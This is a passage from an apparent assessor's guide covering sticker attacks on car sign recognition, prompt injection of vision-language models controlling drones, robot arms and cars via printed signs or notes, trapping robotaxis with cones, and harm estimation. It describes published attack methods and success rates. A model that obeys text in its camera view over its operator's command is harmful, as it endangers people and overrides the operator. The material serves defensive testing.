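Wang and colleagues, who discovered the sign memory described earlier, borrowed or rented four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years for their tests. Earlier researchers had tried such attacks on at most one commercial model. To protect the makers, Wang's team lists five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four it tested.

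One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to test. The researchers chose three published attacks for hiding signs, by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). Each had already worked on models other than the one used to design it. The researchers prepared each attack on two public models, which made 30 combinations of function, attack and public model.

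The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had released the code. Two of the rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of the success rates published in the original papers, and the third did 24 points better. Poor copying therefore probably doesn't explain the failures that followed.

The researchers drove towards the sign at 5 mph, three times for each combination, on an empty car park roof in afternoon sun. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it. For a speed limit, that is when the car passes the sign.

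Without stickers, the cars showed every sign. With stickers, the attack failed on all three runs in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on all three in the other two. Both successes affected the stop-sign function of the same car, but no attack worked on that car's speed-limit function. Each of the two successful attacks failed every time when the researchers prepared it on the other public model.

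The published results were a poor guide to these outcomes. Against unfamiliar models, the published success rates were 18.9% for Eykholt's attack, 46.1% for Zhao's and 89.8% for Jia's. On the cars, Eykholt's and Zhao's attacks each worked in one of ten combinations. Jia's worked in none of its ten, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car. The overall success rate on the cars was 6.67%, compared with a published average of 51.6%.

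Nobody outside the company knows why one function of one car was so vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the carmaker may have tuned the function to avoid false alarms, may be using an older model because cars take years to develop, or may treat stop signs differently from other signs. They can rule out that the other attacks failed because of a map, since no map includes a temporary sign on a car park roof.

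With only three runs per combination, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3), at 95% confidence), even though the researchers argue that further statistical tests are unnecessary because the three results never varied. Their better argument is that each slow approach gave the car many chances to detect the sign. But from 50 metres away, a car takes 22 seconds to reach a sign at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The detector therefore has less time on a road, where a sticker that fails on the roof might do better.

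The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by the five brands, including one brand they did not test. Excluding that brand would reduce the figure to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. Even the lower figure assumes that one model represents everything a brand sells.

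The tests measured a dashboard display, so they cannot show whether any of the cars would have driven through a junction. In an ordinary car whose driver is watching the road, a missing icon may have no effect. The failure to detect a sign matters more if the car acts on signs by itself.

### How remembering a sign changes the result

To test whether the cars kept signs in memory, Wang and colleagues parked each one, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited 20 to 60 seconds before driving past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present on every run. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

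Suppose a car captures 20 frames of a stop sign as it approaches, and an alteration fools the detector in each frame with a probability of 0.9. If one correct frame is enough for the car to remember the sign, the alteration has to work 20 times in a row. Treating the frames as independent gives:

chance of hiding the sign = 0.9²⁰ = 12%

A false sign with the same probability per frame is almost certain to succeed at least once:

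chance of planting a false sign = 1 − 0.1²⁰ ≈ 100%

Even a poor false sign that fools the detector in one frame out of ten would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Real frames are not independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same view. An alteration that makes the detector miss the sign in one frame will probably do so in the next. If all 20 frames always gave the same result, hiding the sign would succeed 90% of the time instead of 12%. The true figure is probably between these, and an assessor can find it only by testing continuous approaches.

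Wang and colleagues developed a similar calculation for use with models that researchers can test frame by frame. It divides the approach into *n* stretches of equal length and measures the share of frames in which the attack works in each stretch, *f*₁ to *fₙ* for hiding and *a*₁ to *aₙ* for planting. The estimated success rates for the whole approach are:

hiding = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₙ*)^(*m*/*n*)

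planting = 1 − [(1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *aₙ*)]^(*m*/*n*)

Here *m* is the number of separate chances the car has to register the sign. It equals *d* ÷ (*v* × *t*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can normally detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to register a sign.

The result depends heavily on *t*, the time the car needs to register a sign. For example, suppose a car approaching at 30 mph can detect a sign from 30 metres, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames in every stretch of the approach. If *t* is one second, the car has about two chances to register the sign and the attack succeeds 79% of the time. If *t* is a twentieth of a second, the car has about 45 chances and the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues knew only that one second was enough, so they averaged over values of *t* from a twentieth of a second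 to one second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

They then printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs and measured them outdoors, first with the model each attack was designed for and then with six others:

| Hiding attack | Frames fooled, intended model | Whole approach, intended model | Frames fooled, other models | Whole approach, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
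| Zhao and colleagues (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The whole-approach figures are estimates from the formula, not counts of cars that missed a sign. The formula also multiplies the results for each stretch as though they were independent, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption for two of the attacks. Against its intended model, Jia's attack fooled 88.9% of frames in the last five metres but only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres away. Eykholt's dropped to 10% between 5 and 10 metres. If one correct detection in the attack's weakest stretch is enough to keep the sign in the car's memory, Jia's attack could hide the sign on at most 3.1% of approaches and Eykholt's on at most 10%, however similar the frames are.

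Memory has the opposite effect on false signs. Zhao's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the same team's sign-planting attack when judged frame by frame on the intended model. Over the whole approach, however, planting a sign succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding one succeeded 45.1% of the time. The gap was wider on models the attacks were not designed for, at 64.2% against 12.4%.

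Later tests on real cars fit this pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested false signs, mostly speed limits, on commercial cars that passed each sign ten times. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. Before each new run, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. Any such test needs to do this, because otherwise one success could be counted several times.

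Memory does not fully explain the results of Wang and colleagues' rooftop tests. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the stickers fooled just one car, which had memory. The two successful stickers must have kept that car's detector from registering the stop sign throughout a 22-second approach. An assessor should therefore check for memory but not rely on it as a defence.

### Machines that treat text in view as an instruction

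Stickers can make a model misread a sign. Some experimental robots, drones and cars use a vision-language model to decide what to do, which creates a different weakness. The model receives the operator's command as text and also reads any text that the camera captures. If someone puts up a notice, the model may read it correctly and then obey it. Researchers use the term prompt injection for placing instructions in material that a model was only supposed to process.

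In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs in four settings. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. Another drone had to find a particular police car. A self-driving system had to choose its next action based on street views, and a small robot car in a university corridor had to decide whether to continue or stop. The researchers used printed signs only with the robot car. They took the drone pictures from a simulator and, for the driving test, added signs digitally to real street photographs.

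The researchers prepared the signs using one set of pictures and tested them on pictures they had held back. The table shows how often two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL, gave the answer the adversary wanted. The first three rows use the held-back pictures.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
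| Drone searching for a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on another vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Burbano and colleagues counted pictures for which the model produced the adversary's answer even without a sign, so their success rates include errors the sign did not cause. In the driving test, the sign raised the rate at which InternVL produced that answer by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o almost never produced it without a sign.

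Press reports give slightly different success rates from the paper's results table. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives the highest rates as 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for drone landing, and the paper's introduction has the same numbers. For the pictures used to prepare the signs, the table gives tracking rates of 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, and GPT-4o rates of 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing. The introduction's figures probably come from an earlier version of the results. The differences are too small to change the conclusion, but an assessor should cite the table.

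These rates all count answers to still pictures, not crashes. For the landing task, the researchers also had a simulated drone fly towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed in the debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign, even though its height, angle and lighting kept changing. This is better evidence about behaviour than the still pictures, but it comes from one simulated scene.

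The signs also need far less space than patterned stickers. When the researchers tried a conventional adversarial pattern on the landing task with a third model, it succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. A pattern of the larger size would hardly fit on a roof. People nearby can read the signs, but signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in the examples the researchers tried, so passers-by may not always understand them.

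Burbano and colleagues assumed a well-informed adversary, who could question the same model the machine used and knew the written instructions its developers had given it. The researchers argue that such instructions often appear in product documentation or leak. This may be true of a drone that runs on a public model, but less so of one whose maker trained its own. The adversary did not need to know exactly what the camera would capture, because the general signs worked on about 71% of new landing pictures. Signs prepared for a single view worked on 84.4% of the pictures used to prepare them but on only 48.4% of new ones, so an assessor who tests a sign on one photograph may get a misleading result.

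In one robot-car test, GPT-4o identified that the car might collide if it moved forward, but still directed it forward because a sign suggested that this was safe. The error was relying on the sign. More accurate perception would not have prevented it, since the model had already identified both the obstacle and the sign.

### Tests on newer models and other machines

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested printed notes on models that plan a robot arm's movements. The arm had to sort toy fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. The researchers wrote 20 misleading notes, each meant to cause a particular wrong action, and one harmless note as a control. They photographed each note in three layouts of the table and combined every photograph with three versions of the operator's command. They ran each combination ten times on each of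 three models, for a total of 5,670 trials.

The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. These rates are much lower than those in *CHAI*, but the adversary was also much more limited, because Samarakoon and colleagues fixed the notes in advance instead of improving them after each answer. The tasks and two of the three models also differed, so the gap doesn't show that sorting robots are safer than drones.

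The notes misled all three models most often when the command spelled out the full sorting rule. With Gemini, they succeeded in 41.2% of those trials, compared with 21.3% when the command only named the basket. Developers might expect clearer instructions to make a robot harder to mislead, so the assessor should test the commands that operators really use.

When a model followed a note, its explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of cases. An operator who records these explanations could check them for mentions of notes after an incident. Such mentions are less useful for preventing an incident, because explanations also mentioned notes that the models rejected.

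In these tests, the researchers gave each model a photograph and compared the plan it returned with the correct one, but the arm never moved. In practice, the arm might have failed to carry out the plan, or a separate safety check might have stopped it.

Newer models still have the underlying weakness. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) placed instructions in images and adapted them to each model's responses. Without added defences, these attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5.5, 47% against Claude Opus 4.7 and 85% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests did not involve robots, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a machine would move wrongly, but they are a reason not to dismiss *CHAI* because its models are old.

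The defences in these papers also need harder tests. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple ones: a warning to the model about text in the scene, a second check of each plan, and software that covers text before the model receives the picture. Covering the text stopped all the attacks, while the other two were 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, no single defence brought the attack success rate close to zero on all three models, even though the researchers had prepared the images against undefended models. An adversary who adapted the images to the defences might succeed more often.

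A test needs both false and genuine notices, because a robot that never obeys a false notice may be ignoring every notice, including one that would prevent an accident. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited pictures of real streets. An unprotected model obeyed a turning instruction on an advertising billboard, although the user had told it to drive ahead. It also ignored a sign saying that the road was closed. The paper's proposed system rejected the billboard and stopped for the closure. These are two chosen examples, not a measured success rate.

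None of these experiments tested a finished product. Burbano and colleagues write that several commercial controllers allow developers to run such models on drones, which shows only that it is possible. In the UC Santa Cruz announcement, co-author Alvaro Cardenas says he expects vision-language models to play a major role in future robots, but neither the paper nor the announcement names a machine in service that is controlled by one. The assessor therefore has to ask the manufacturer whether the machine uses such a model, whether the model receives text from the camera, and whether it can start a movement or only describe the scene. If the model only describes the scene to a human operator, a misleading sign can still do harm, but only if the operator is misled too.

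### A ladder of tests

An assessor rarely has the time or money to test every altered sign on a real vehicle, so it makes sense to run cheap tests on many alterations first, then more realistic tests on a smaller number.

| Test | What the tester does | What the result can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gives separate pictures to one model | Which alterations cause errors, and which of two models makes more | Whether the machine would act on an error |
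| Recorded drive | Plays footage of a whole approach through the machine's software | Whether an error lasts, and whether memory corrects it or preserves it | What the camera would capture after the machine braked or turned |
| Closed-loop simulation | Lets the software control a simulated machine | How errors affect movement at many speeds and in many layouts | Whether real cameras, light and brakes would behave the same way |
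| Test track | Drives the real machine past real objects | What this machine does under these conditions | How often it would fail elsewhere, or how often anyone would try |

An assessor can't tell from the label "physical" which of these tests the researchers ran. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) calls its test physical because the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them. The printed signs were much smaller than real ones, and the examples they show were photographed from half a metre away, where a car would have no room left to stop. The test belongs in the table's first row, although it used real paper and a real camera.

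Tests on recorded footage are open-loop, meaning that the machine's decisions have no effect on what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, the decisions change the input, so when a car brakes, its next images show the view after braking. This feedback can correct an error, if the car slows down and gets a second look at a sign, or make it worse, if a small swerve puts the sign out of view.

*Dynamic Deception* (2026) shows why it matters whether a test measures a car's detector or the car's behaviour. In the study, simulated pedestrians wore patterned shirts meant to make the detector report a stop sign instead of people. The study first tested the detector alone, ignoring steering and braking, and then the car's behaviour. In the detector test, every pedestrian reported as a stop sign counts towards the attack's success. But a car that detects a stop sign will probably stop, as it should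 for a pedestrian. The danger comes a few seconds later if the car, having stopped for the supposed sign, drives on while the people are still crossing.

Comparisons of open-loop and closed-loop results should use the same adversary. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which altered the text given to a driving model, treats its open-loop result as an upper limit on manipulation and its closed-loop result as the realistic effect. However, the open-loop adversary could search through many alterations, while the closed-loop adversary got one random alteration each time. Any drop in success could therefore come from the weaker adversary rather than the car's ability to recover. Testing the same alterations in both settings would distinguish between these explanations.

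Driving systems being compared should also have the same sensors and the same task. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compared only camera-based systems in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and tested them in the same two situations, a pedestrian crossing and a motorway where the attack was meant to affect the steering.

Simulators often combine several outcomes into one score, which can hide the harm. *AD²* (2026), another study in CARLA, multiplied the share of the route a car completed by a penalty for each kind of violation. The penalty was 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 0.5, and so does a car that stops safely halfway and stays there. The assessor should report collisions, missed signs and unfinished routes separately.

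For the invented fleet of 100 driverless taxis, suppose the company wants to know whether someone could make a taxi pass a stop sign without stopping. The threat model calls for testing a missing or covered sign first. Suppose the team also prepares 200 altered signs, with these invented results:

| Test | Signs tested | Signs that caused the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign model, separate pictures | 200 | 60 misread in at least half the pictures |
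| Recorded approaches | 60, plus 20 that the model had read correctly | 9 stayed hidden for a whole approach |
| Closed-loop simulation | 9, plus 10 that had failed | 1 made the taxi drive through |
| Test track | 1, plus 4 that had failed | 0 in 30 runs each |

Most of the nine hidden signs made no difference in the simulation because the taxi used its map to determine where to stop. This works only if the map is right, so the team should repeat the simulation with a sign that the map doesn't yet include, such as a new one at roadworks.

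The team also retests some signs that failed earlier, because a sign that does poorly in the model test may still work on a real vehicle. On the car park roof, an attack with a published success rate of 18.9% worked every time on one car, while an attack with a rate of 89.8% did not work on any.

The last row is reassuring but does not prove that the signs are harmless. If a sign causes no failures in 30 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). Reducing that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs of each sign, and estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change. Most teams will therefore have to use simulation for larger numbers of runs and use the track to check the simulator. If the one sign that worked in simulation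 has no effect on the track, the team should find out whether the simulator exaggerates the attack or the track runs did not include the speed and light in which it works.

The record of each test should include the software version, speed, distance, lighting and number of runs, and whether the tester cleared the machine's memory between runs. It should also report the outcome as the tester measured it, for example "The model chose the crowded roof in 71% of new pictures", so that another team can check it. It should not conclude from such a result that "signs can hijack drones" if nobody flew a drone in the test.

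## Stopping automated vehicles by exploiting their caution

A driverless taxi stays out of coned-off space and waits for anyone right beside it to move away. Both rules protect people, but they also let anyone hold the car in place by setting out a few cones or standing next to it, without fooling its sensors.

Human drivers follow much the same rules, but a driver who finds cones around her car, with no roadworks in sight, can get out and move them or ask the person who put them there what he is doing. An empty automated taxi has nobody on board to move the cones, and its software often can't determine from a camera image whether the person who placed them had the authority to close the road. The car therefore tends to stay where it is until someone clears the way.

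### San Francisco, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable San Francisco's driverless taxis with traffic cones. The group was campaigning against the expansion of Waymo's and Cruise's services (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The method suited a protest because it did no obvious damage and worked well on video.

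These protesters put their cones on the cars, whereas the man in Denver put his on the road, and the two methods may work differently. Tangermann first says the Denver taxis stopped because they treat cones as no-go zones, but later says the man and earlier protesters obstructed the cars' cameras. An object resting on the car could well block a sensor, while a cone on the road leaves the view clear. An assessor should test the two methods separately, because software that recognises an object on the bonnet would not help with a ring of cones on the road.

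The second case used ordinary ride requests instead of cones. In 2025 a prankster named Walz reportedly arranged for about 50 driverless taxis to be sent to one dead-end street near Coit Tower in San Francisco (Hoodline, 2025). Each taxi that responded was working as intended, but that many cars on a dead-end street obstruct one another. In the hypothetical fleet of 100 taxis, 50 such orders would also take half the cars away from other customers. Testing a single vehicle would not reveal this weakness, because it lies in the system that assigns cars to customers.

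In January 2026, a man used only his body to hold three passengers in a stationary Waymo for about six minutes. The car stayed still to protect him, even though he was the attacker. A human taxi driver might have edged away, at some risk to the attacker, but the passengers had no way to do so.

### The Denver incidents

Waymo opened its Denver service in September 2026, and the eggings began the same month. The police report, as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, describes a man who stopped his car in front of the taxis and placed cones around them "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He then threw eggs, sometimes from his seat, and drove off. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* adds that he occasionally left the cones behind, so a taxi could remain stuck after he left.

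A Waymo investigator told a detective about roughly 30 incidents and attributed them all to the same suspect, according to Jalopnik, which cites the local news site Denverite. Waymo sought charges in seven of them. The count is plausible, because the taxis film their surroundings, but it comes from the company that wants the man charged.

Nobody has publicly identified the man, so his motive is a guess. His Toyota is registered to a fleet that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing company that competes with Waymo. Tangermann and Jalopnik both suggest that he resents the competition, but the registration shows only which car he was using.

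Denver Deputy District Attorney Philip Reinert at first called the case a civil matter. The office's spokesman, Matt Jablow, told The Denver Post that it did not consider the eggings criminal, since they had not damaged the cars. That reasoning leaves out the trapping, which is the part specific to driverless cars. A cone that holds a taxi for ten minutes damages nothing, but the passenger may miss a train and traffic may back up behind the car.

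The office then changed its approach, and Jablow told Denverite that it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop the man. Jason Dunn, a former US Attorney for Colorado, thought the costs were probably high enough for a charge of criminal mischief, according to Head Topics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, which summarises a Daily Mail story. On 3 December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating whether the man had committed a prosecutable crime.

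The cost of the eggings matters if the case depends on damage, but the reported figures differ. Waymo says it took the cars out of service for professional cleaning after each attack, and nobody reports permanent damage. Tangermann puts the total cost at roughly $2,000, and Attack of the Fanboy gives the same amount "so far". Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) gives about $2,000 for cleaning. Stumpf gives "up to $2,000" to clean the egged cars, which could mean all of them or each. Head Topics reports about $800 per incident for cleaning, rising to $2,000 with downtime and labour.

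| What the figure might cover | Cost per incident | Cost of 30 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 for all 30 incidents | $67 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 for the seven that Waymo took to the police | $286 | $8,600 |
| $800 per incident, cleaning only | $800 | $24,000 |
| $2,000 per incident, with downtime and labour | $2,000 | $60,000 |

The highest total is 30 times the lowest. A cost of $67 seems low for professionally cleaning a car, let alone for cleaning it and covering the fares lost in the meantime. The per-incident reading would make more sense, but it comes from a summary of another outlet's story. An assessor who wants to use the Denver costs should ask Waymo for the invoices.

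### Vandalism, crowds and ordinary breakdowns

News reports tend to list all hostile acts against driverless taxis together. An assessor can separate them by asking whether the same act would have stopped a car with a driver.

San Francisco prosecutors accused a woman of slashing the tyres of 17 Waymos over three days in June 2024, in some cases with riders inside, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Woman tire-slashed 17 robotaxis, prosecutors say. But Waymo was watching* (2024). She pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, she vandalised the cars without exploiting how they drive, and better software would not have kept them moving.

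Some cases involve both exploiting a vehicle's caution and ordinary vandalism. CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* describes a complaint alleging that a man jumped onto a Waymo's bonnet in July 2025 and put a cone on its sensors. The complaint also accuses him of damaging the tyres and mirror of a second taxi, and of caving in the windscreen of another with a passenger inside. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025) lists charges based on the cost of the damage, with three counts above $400 and one below. A risk assessment should count the cone separately from the windscreen, however a court classifies them. It should also separate the use of cones from the use of eggs in the Denver incidents.

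Jalopnik compares the Denver man with people who egged Waymo's vehicles in Phoenix some years ago. But *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (The Truth About Cars, 2021) describes mostly plain vandalism, including a man who followed the vans all day to egg several of them. The cones it mentions are ice cream cones that people threw at the vans, so a keyword search for traffic cone incidents would wrongly count it.

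Crowds are harder to classify. Frances Wang (2025), in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco as people climb*, describes a night when people in the Marina District climbed on an empty Waymo and three of the taxis stalled. A crowd sitting on a car would hold up most human drivers too. Police officers had to clear a path, and even then the taxi paused before driving away. The transport policy expert Selika Josiah Talbott blamed that pause on the people around the car. An assessor could attribute only this extra delay to the car's caution.

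Automated vehicles also get stuck when no adversary is involved. In August 2026 a Waymo got stuck among cones and lane closures on Denver's Colfax Avenue, Westword reports. In Atlanta, a passenger said a Waymo taxi trying to leave a car park stopped sideways across the road after encountering a beam hung with chains. The passenger's account is the only source for Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot*.

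An operator shouldn't count these incidents as attacks, but they are useful for choosing what to test, because a person could deliberately arrange anything that traps a car by accident. The vehicle's log may look the same in both cases, showing only that the taxi detected cones and stayed still. The operator has to check the video to see who put them there.

### Why the car can't simply push past

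The obvious remedy is a car that gives up waiting and drives through. Whether that would reduce harm depends on how likely it is that the obstacle is there for a good reason. Let *p* be the probability that moving would endanger someone, *H* the harm if the car moves in that case, and *C* the harm of waiting when it could have moved safely. Moving is the better choice only if:

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

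If hitting a road worker is 1,000 times as bad as a pointless wait, the car should move only if *p* is below about 0.1%. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car and waiting becomes 50 times as harmful, the limit rises to about 4.8%, so the car would still need to be more than 95% sure that moving was safe.

A car can rarely be that confident that cones on a city street are fake. If a city has 2,000 genuine sets of cones and a prankster adds one, 99.95% of the sets are still genuine. A car could do better by using other evidence, such as a stranger taking the cones out of a car boot a minute earlier and now throwing eggs. Software that weighed such evidence might have freed some of the taxis in Denver. But it would also give the next adversary a reason to look more like a road crew, and it could make a dangerous mistake when a real crew works out of an unmarked car.

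There is less to find out when people are blocking the car. In the January case, a person was already close enough for the car to hit, and knowing that he was hostile would not have made it safe to drive into him. Talbott similarly warns that a moving car could crush the people playing on it in the Marina crowd. The car might still leave if there is clear space on another side, so the assessor should test whether it looks for a safe exit before testing whether it will push through.

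Driverless taxis are also sometimes not cautious enough. On 20 September 2026, a Waymo drove into a farmers' market in Denver, and TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) reports that nobody there knew how to stop it. School officials in Austin found that Waymos had illegally passed school buses with their stop signs out, and in January 2026 a Waymo in California struck a child, causing minor injuries, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Responding to the cones by making the cars less cautious in all situations could lead to more failures like these.

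An automated vehicle that stops can be hit from behind. In August 2026 a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the human driver for following too closely, according to *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026). Someone who deliberately made an automated taxi brake could cause the same kind of collision. An assessor should therefore count injuries in the vehicles behind as a possible harm, even where the law puts the fault on their drivers.

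### Who bears the delay

Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the result, estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury over its 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. If that estimate is even roughly right, Waymo has good reason not to give up much caution to reduce stoppages. But the estimate leaves out the time people spend trapped, so it can't show whether the company has the balance right. Waymo calls vandalism unacceptable and says it supports whatever action police officers think appropriate. Talbott wants strict enforcement, at least at first, to send a message.

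Passengers disagree about how bad it is to be stuck. Jeff Hunley, who was riding in one of the Denver taxis during an egging, told The New York Times that he was "more shocked than scared" and felt safe inside. He doubted that the man had even noticed him. One of the January passengers, whose car was equally stuck but had a man punching at the windows, has stopped taking Waymos at night. The length of a stoppage is therefore a poor measure of its harm, and an operator should record whether anyone was inside and whether someone was threatening them.

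Emergency crews have no say in whether a taxi stops in front of them. A self-driving car blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin, the Texas Tribune reported. Officials from Austin and San Francisco complained to federal safety regulators in a private meeting that Waymo was "backsliding", according to The Verge Today's *Google waymo* (2026), which relays a recording obtained by Wired. A crew stuck behind a taxi is delayed whether a prankster or a software fault stopped it. The 2023 protesters may have meant to inconvenience only two companies, but they could not control who else needed the street.

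### What remote staff can do

Waymo has staff who help its cars remotely, but they can't just take over the driving. In the Atlanta incident, the representative tried and failed to get the car to recognise a way out. He then told the passenger that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and that he would bring in another specialist. Viewers were surprised that he could only suggest a move and couldn't override the car.

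That limit provides some protection, because the more a remote worker can make a car do, the more damage an intruder or a deceived worker could cause. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) quotes the US senator Ed Markey, who fears that hostile people could take over an overseas assistance centre and gain almost a driver's control over thousands of vehicles. But if the worker can only make suggestions, the car remains cautious, and an adversary can still exploit that caution to trap it.

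A remote worker is probably most useful for judging whether the cones are genuine, which the car can't do. The worker can look at the video, check the city's list of roadworks, talk to the passenger and call the police. But the worker can't move the cones remotely, so if the car has no safe way around them, someone has to go there, as the police did in the Marina.

The number of cars stuck at the same time also matters. Suppose the invented taxi company has five remote workers and each stuck car takes one of them four minutes. A single stuck taxi gets help immediately. If 50 are stuck at once, the workers need 40 minutes to free them all, and a passenger with an attacker at the window may be near the end of the queue unless the company can put that call first.

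## Turning test results into an estimate of harm

An attack success rate measures how often attempts to manipulate a system succeed. Estimating harm also requires knowing how many people will try, how persistent they are, and who suffers when they succeed. An image service that lets through 40% of altered pictures has a much bigger problem if thousands of people submit them than if hardly anyone does.

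To get from a test result to an estimate of harm, an assessor needs six quantities:

1. **Opportunities:** the harmful uploads a filter would normally catch, or the taxis on the road.
2. **Share attempted:** the proportion of those opportunities that someone tries to exploit.
3. **Success per attempt** (*p*): the chance that one try works.
4. **Number of attempts** (*k*): how many times the person tries before giving up.
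5. **Exposure before correction:** how many people see the picture before its removal, or how long the taxi stands still.
6. **Severity:** the harm done by each view or each minute.

If the attempts are independent, the estimate is:

expected harm = opportunities × share attempted × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] × exposure × severity

A test of the filter or vehicle supplies only *p*, and perhaps some idea of *k*. The rest has to come from the operator's records or from judgement.

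### The image service with assumed numbers

Every figure in this example is an assumption. As before, the invented image-sharing service receives 1,000 harmful uploads a day, and its filter would catch 95% of them unaltered. Users alter 20% of the harmful uploads, and 40% of the altered pictures that the filter would otherwise have caught get through. The number missed each day is:

50 + (950 × 0.20 × 0.40) = 50 + 76 = 126

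If each user who alters a picture makes up to three independent attempts, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. The filter then misses 50 + (190 × 0.784), or about 199 pictures a day.

The next table starts from the single-attempt result of 126 and changes one assumption at a time. The ranges are also invented, but they are wider for quantities that an operator would find harder to measure.

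| Assumption | Range tried | Pictures missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful uploads that users alter | 2% to 60% | 58 to 278 |
| Attempts per altered picture | 1 to 10 | 126 to 239 |
| Success per attempt | 30% to 50% | 107 to 145 |
| Share caught if unaltered | 97% to 93% | 108 to 144 |
| Harmful uploads per day | 800 to 1,200 | 101 to 151 |

The share of pictures that users alter affects the result most, but only because it is so uncertain; doubling either that share or the success rate would raise the total to 202. The share also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If users alter 190 of the pictures that the filter would otherwise catch, the total cannot exceed 240, however often they try. Testing another thousand images would narrow the range in the third row of the table, but the operator would learn more from finding out how many users alter their pictures.

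The harm from missed pictures also depends on how often people view them. Suppose each missed picture stays up for five hours and gets 40 views an hour. The 126 pictures then get 25,200 views a day. A filter that nobody could evade would reduce this to 10,000, because it would still miss 50 pictures. Removing every missed picture within an hour would reduce it to at most 5,040 without improving the filter.

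The number of views is a reasonable measure of harm from pornography that strangers come across, but a poor one for an intimate picture, because one view by the victim's employer may cause most of the harm. The assessor should therefore estimate each type of harm separately instead of adding up the views.

### Why averages can mislead

The figure of 199 assumes that every picture has the same 40% chance on every attempt. A test might also produce an average of 40% because some pictures are easy to get through and others nearly impossible:

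| Chance of success on each attempt | Success within three attempts | Pictures missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for every picture | 78% | 199 |
| 70% for half the pictures, 10% for the other half | 62% | 168 |
| 100% for two in five pictures, 0% for the rest | 40% | 126 |

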